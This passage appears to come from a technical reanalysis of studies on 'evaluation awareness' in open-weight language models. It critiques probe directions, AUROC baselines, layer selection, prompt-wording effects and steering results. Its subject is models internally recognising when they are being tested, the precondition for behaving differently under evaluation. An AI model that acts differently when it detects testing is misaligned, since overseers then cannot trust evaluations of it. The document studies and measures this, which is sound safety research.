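Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its AUROC at the best layer was from 0.5 (the folded AUROC minus 0.5). Larger models scored higher, and the paper describes the trend as a power law. The paper leaves out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues suspected that these models had seen benchmark data during training.

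*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the Gemma 2 family, the best-layer AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it peaked at 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of model size was about −0.55, compared with 0.60 for Chaudhary and colleagues' models.

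The two correlations come from different sets of models, and both sets are small. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.13 to 0.85 for the positive correlation and from −0.87 to 0.07 for the negative one.

Manek's main claim is that the best layer comes much earlier in the larger Qwen and Gemma models than in the smaller ones, where it was mostly near the end of the network. It was 97% of the way through Qwen 3B but only 2% of the way through Qwen 14B. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the test context more abstractly, in a form available from the earliest layers.

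The result for Qwen 14B doesn't fit that suggestion. By Manek's layer numbering, its best layer is the input to the first block, before attention has brought in any context. There, a token's activation depends only on which token it is, so the mean-pooled score depends only on how often each token appears. The direction comes from activations at the answers A and B, so at this layer it can only be the difference between the model's input vectors for those two letters. That direction still had an AUROC of 0.754.

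### Word counts and content-free directions

Noël's reanalysis started with the test prompts. A classifier using only word counts separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone scored 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the testing prompts, and "write" and "message" marked the user requests. This shows that a direction related to the multiple-choice format could separate the classes without any connection to evaluation. The word-count classifier scored higher than the evaluation-awareness directions, but that doesn't make it a better detector, because it was trained on labels from the test set and the directions weren't.

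*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reached a similar conclusion by rewriting prompts. Probes trained on an ordinary contrast between benchmark and deployment prompts mostly detected the benchmark format, and they failed when the rewrites moved that format to deployment prompts.

Noël then computed a floor, the average score of content-free directions under Manek's scoring rule. For four Qwen 2.5 models, Noël built 200 sign-flipped directions from the contrast questions Manek had released and took each direction's best folded score across layers. The floors' distances from 0.5 were 70% to 116% of those of Manek's published values.

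The floor depended on the prompt format. Manek's released code contains two versions, one based on the system prompt and one on the user's turn, with no record of which produced the published numbers. For the smallest model, the published AUROC of 0.711 is 2.1 standard deviations above the floor with one version (0.648) but only 0.2 above it with the other (0.706). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUROC of 0.690 is below both floors (0.720 and 0.703).

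One of the four models was at least two standard deviations above its floor with the system-prompt version, and two others were with the user-turn version. No model passed with both, but only the version that produced the published number provides the right floor. The count is one or two out of four, depending on which version that was.

Sign-flipped draws can contain much of the real direction, which would make the floor too high. That seems unlikely here because the difference from a single pair in Manek's data has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, so flipping signs should leave little of it. Noël also couldn't distinguish the sign-flipped floors from those given by random vectors that changed gradually from layer to layer.

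Length is not the main reason for these high floors either, since most of them are well above the 0.595 that length achieves. Vocabulary and layout are more likely explanations. Activation norm is another possible one, but there is no norm-only baseline for these prompts.

### The comparison with refusal

Noël repeated the comparison on refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions from work by Arditi and colleagues, who argued that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering both evaluation awareness and refusal, only three real directions scored at least two standard deviations above their floor. The excess over the floor ranged from −0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations.

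Word counts separate the refusal prompts as well as they separate the evaluation prompts, with an AUROC of 0.993. Length separates the refusal prompts with an AUROC of 0.799, better than it separates the evaluation prompts. But the standardised excesses were similar for the two concepts, so Noël concludes that how easily surface features separate the classes doesn't by itself determine whether a direction beats its floor. Refusal directions also had AUROCs near 1, the maximum, so they could exceed a high floor only slightly. If Arditi and colleagues are right that refusal depends on a single direction, failing this test doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept.

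The count of three out of 11 understates how well the real directions did. Their median excess was 1.8 standard deviations, whereas directions no better than content-free ones would have a median near zero. The combinations aren't independent and best-layer scores aren't Gaussian, but as a group the real directions probably contain some information that the content-free ones lack.

Some of these floors may also be too high. For evaluation awareness, Noël used new prompt pairs that wrap the same task in two different introductions. The difference from a single pair already has a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, so flipping signs within pairs would produce nearly the same direction again and hardly change the folded score. Shuffling labels across pairs would reduce this problem but not remove it. Random directions drawn without the prompts avoid it, but Noël's still set a high floor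 because they had too many effectively independent layers.

### Wording and unstated choices

Noël wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. For each pair, Noël built a direction in each of four Qwen 2.5 models and correlated the score at the best layer with model size. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94.

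Three of the pairs share the same description of a monitored trial. The correlation was 0.94 when the contrasting text described an agent partway through a job, −0.82 when it described a private chat, and −0.02 when it described a busy software service.

With only four models, chance alone often produces large correlations of either sign. But the trends for the 36 pairs were similar when Noël computed them on separate halves of the test prompts (a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller halves), so the wording does affect the trend. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, although up to 83% of the pairs gave a positive one.

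The directions also varied with the wording. Directions from different pairs of introductions had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same introductions but different tasks.

Published descriptions also leave choices open, such as which layers to include, whether to drop whitespace tokens and how to encode line breaks. Noël scored 12 versions of the method that all fit the published description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than ten times as much as the model did. During the project, a change in line-break characters reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

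### What remains of the two published claims

The upward trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers, and a best-layer score rises with the number of layers to choose from, so scores could increase with size even if awareness didn't. Noël estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the inflation was only weakly correlated with size (0.146).

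The correction is a limited success. It addresses the choice of layer, but not whether a content-free direction would have shown the same trend. Testing that would require rerunning all 15 models with the original contrast prompts. The corrected correlation has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.83. The paper also names only ten models outside the Qwen family, although it gives a total of 15. An interval based on ten models would include zero.

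Two of the released files of per-layer scores have their layer and prompt axes swapped relative to the others. Noël could reproduce a published size trend with the files as stored, but swapping the axes to match the other files reversed the trend's sign. Noël takes no position on which orientation is right and has contacted both groups.

Larger models may represent the difference between multiple-choice questions and user requests more prominently, so even a robust trend wouldn't show that they are more aware of being tested.

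Noël classifies Manek's depth result as not identified, meaning the data can't determine the best layer precisely enough. AUROC is nearly the same over many layers, so small changes in the test prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer ranged over 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the least stable one.

Those ranges don't rule out Manek's shift, since a move from 97% to 2% of the network's depth is much larger than 26%. The shift may be real for some models, but if the probe at the best layer in one of the large models only tracks word count, the shift is weak evidence of where models represent evaluation.

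### Random directions that stayed near chance

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found no comparable problem with random directions. They built their real direction from 16 pairs of prompts, using the activations at each prompt's last token. The prompts in a pair share a task and differ in a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The test set had 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 real user requests from the WildChat collection.

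In each of six models, the real direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. The random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer, with narrow error bands.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Noël's test of Manek's scores | Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 200 multiple-choice questions and 200 user requests | 100 honesty-benchmark prompts and 100 user requests |
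| Models | Four, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Six, with 7 to 49 billion parameters |
| Activation | Mean over tokens | Last token |
| Score | Folded, at the best layer | Signed, at each layer separately |
| Content-free directions | Sign-flipped pairs | Isotropic random vectors |
| Draws | 200 | Ten seeds, with an unclear number of directions per seed |

The scoring rule alone could explain most of the difference in the averages. Noël's content-free directions had an average folded AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. If their signed AUROCs were Gaussian around 0.5, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The same directions would then produce quite different summaries:

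| Summary of the same directions | Typical AUROC |
|---|---|
| Signed, one layer | 0.50 |
| Folded, one layer | 0.60 |
| Folded, best of 5 independent layers | 0.68 |
| Folded, best of 10 independent layers | 0.72 |

The last two values are close to Noël's floors, so an average of 0.50 in one study is compatible with a floor of 0.70 in the other. The signed average would have been near 0.5 in any case.

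### What the error bands can show

The width of the bands is more informative than the average. Each band covers one standard deviation on either side of the average across ten seeds. If each seed used one direction, and the directions behaved like Noël's, the bands would run from about 0.38 to 0.62. The paper describes them as tightly concentrated around 0.5 but gives no number for their width. Random variation in the choice of prompts alone produces a spread of about ±0.04.

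The paper is unclear about how many random directions each seed used. The caption for the random baseline says that each seed used a fresh direction, but the reproducibility notes number the directions within a seed, which suggests there may have been several. If each plotted value averaged ten independent directions, a true spread of 0.12 would shrink to about 0.04, so narrow bands would not show that individual directions behave alike. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test prompts stayed fixed or changed with the seed.

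The spread of the random directions' scores also affects how impressive an AUROC of 0.7 is, because the real direction's score comes from its best layer. Suppose the layers amount to ten independent tries and the sign is fixed in advance. With a standard deviation of 0.04, a random direction's best score would typically be 0.56, far below 0.7. With a standard deviation of 0.12, it would typically be 0.68, so a real direction at 0.7 would be unremarkable. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau could settle this without rerunning the models by reporting each random direction's best-layer score.

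If the bands really are narrow for single directions, the data and the pooling probably also contribute to the disagreement. MASK prompts and user requests are both mostly free-form text, so they may differ less in layout than multiple-choice questions and user requests do. After a chat template, the last token is the same for every prompt, while mean pooling includes every word that differs between the classes. Similar layouts and a shared last token would both lower the separation ratio and bring random directions closer to 0.5. Larger models may also differ from Noël's small ones in this respect.

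### Whether the trained direction detects evaluation

The real direction could still be picking up a surface difference that random directions miss. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau acknowledge that their test classes differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the real direction is unlikely to depend on these differences because it comes from prompts closely matched on all three. This is a good reason to trust the construction, though a direction built from such prompts can still happen to align with a format difference in the test set.

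The sign of the direction is a more serious concern. In Nemotron-49B, the last-token AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. With mean pooling, it was about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, so user requests tended to score on the "evaluation" side. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau had set a decision threshold using two other benchmarks, one on maths and one on common misconceptions, and its orientation was wrong for MASK. A direction that detects evaluation in general should put all three benchmarks on the same side. AUROC was also below chance at several layers in the Olmo models.

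The comparison with random directions was more informative in another of their experiments. They gave the models 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response showed awareness of being tested. They then checked whether the real direction's score on a prompt predicted the judgement. The real direction's strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was lower than the strongest correlation for a random direction.

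This is a weak test of awareness, because at least 93.9% of the responses showed no sign of it and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. But the direction is evidently a poor predictor of which prompts lead a model to mention being tested.

Adding the direction to the activations raised the average judgement by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in Qwen3-8B, and by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model. This supports a link between the direction and talk of evaluation. But the direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may work much like inserting those words, whether or not the model normally uses the direction to recognise a test.

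Several comparisons are still missing. Word-count and length baselines on the MASK and WildChat prompts would show how much those classes differ on the surface, and rewording the 16 pairs would test whether the result depends on one set of phrases. Scoring the same random directions on both test sets in the same models, with both last-token and mean pooling, would separate the effects of data and pooling.
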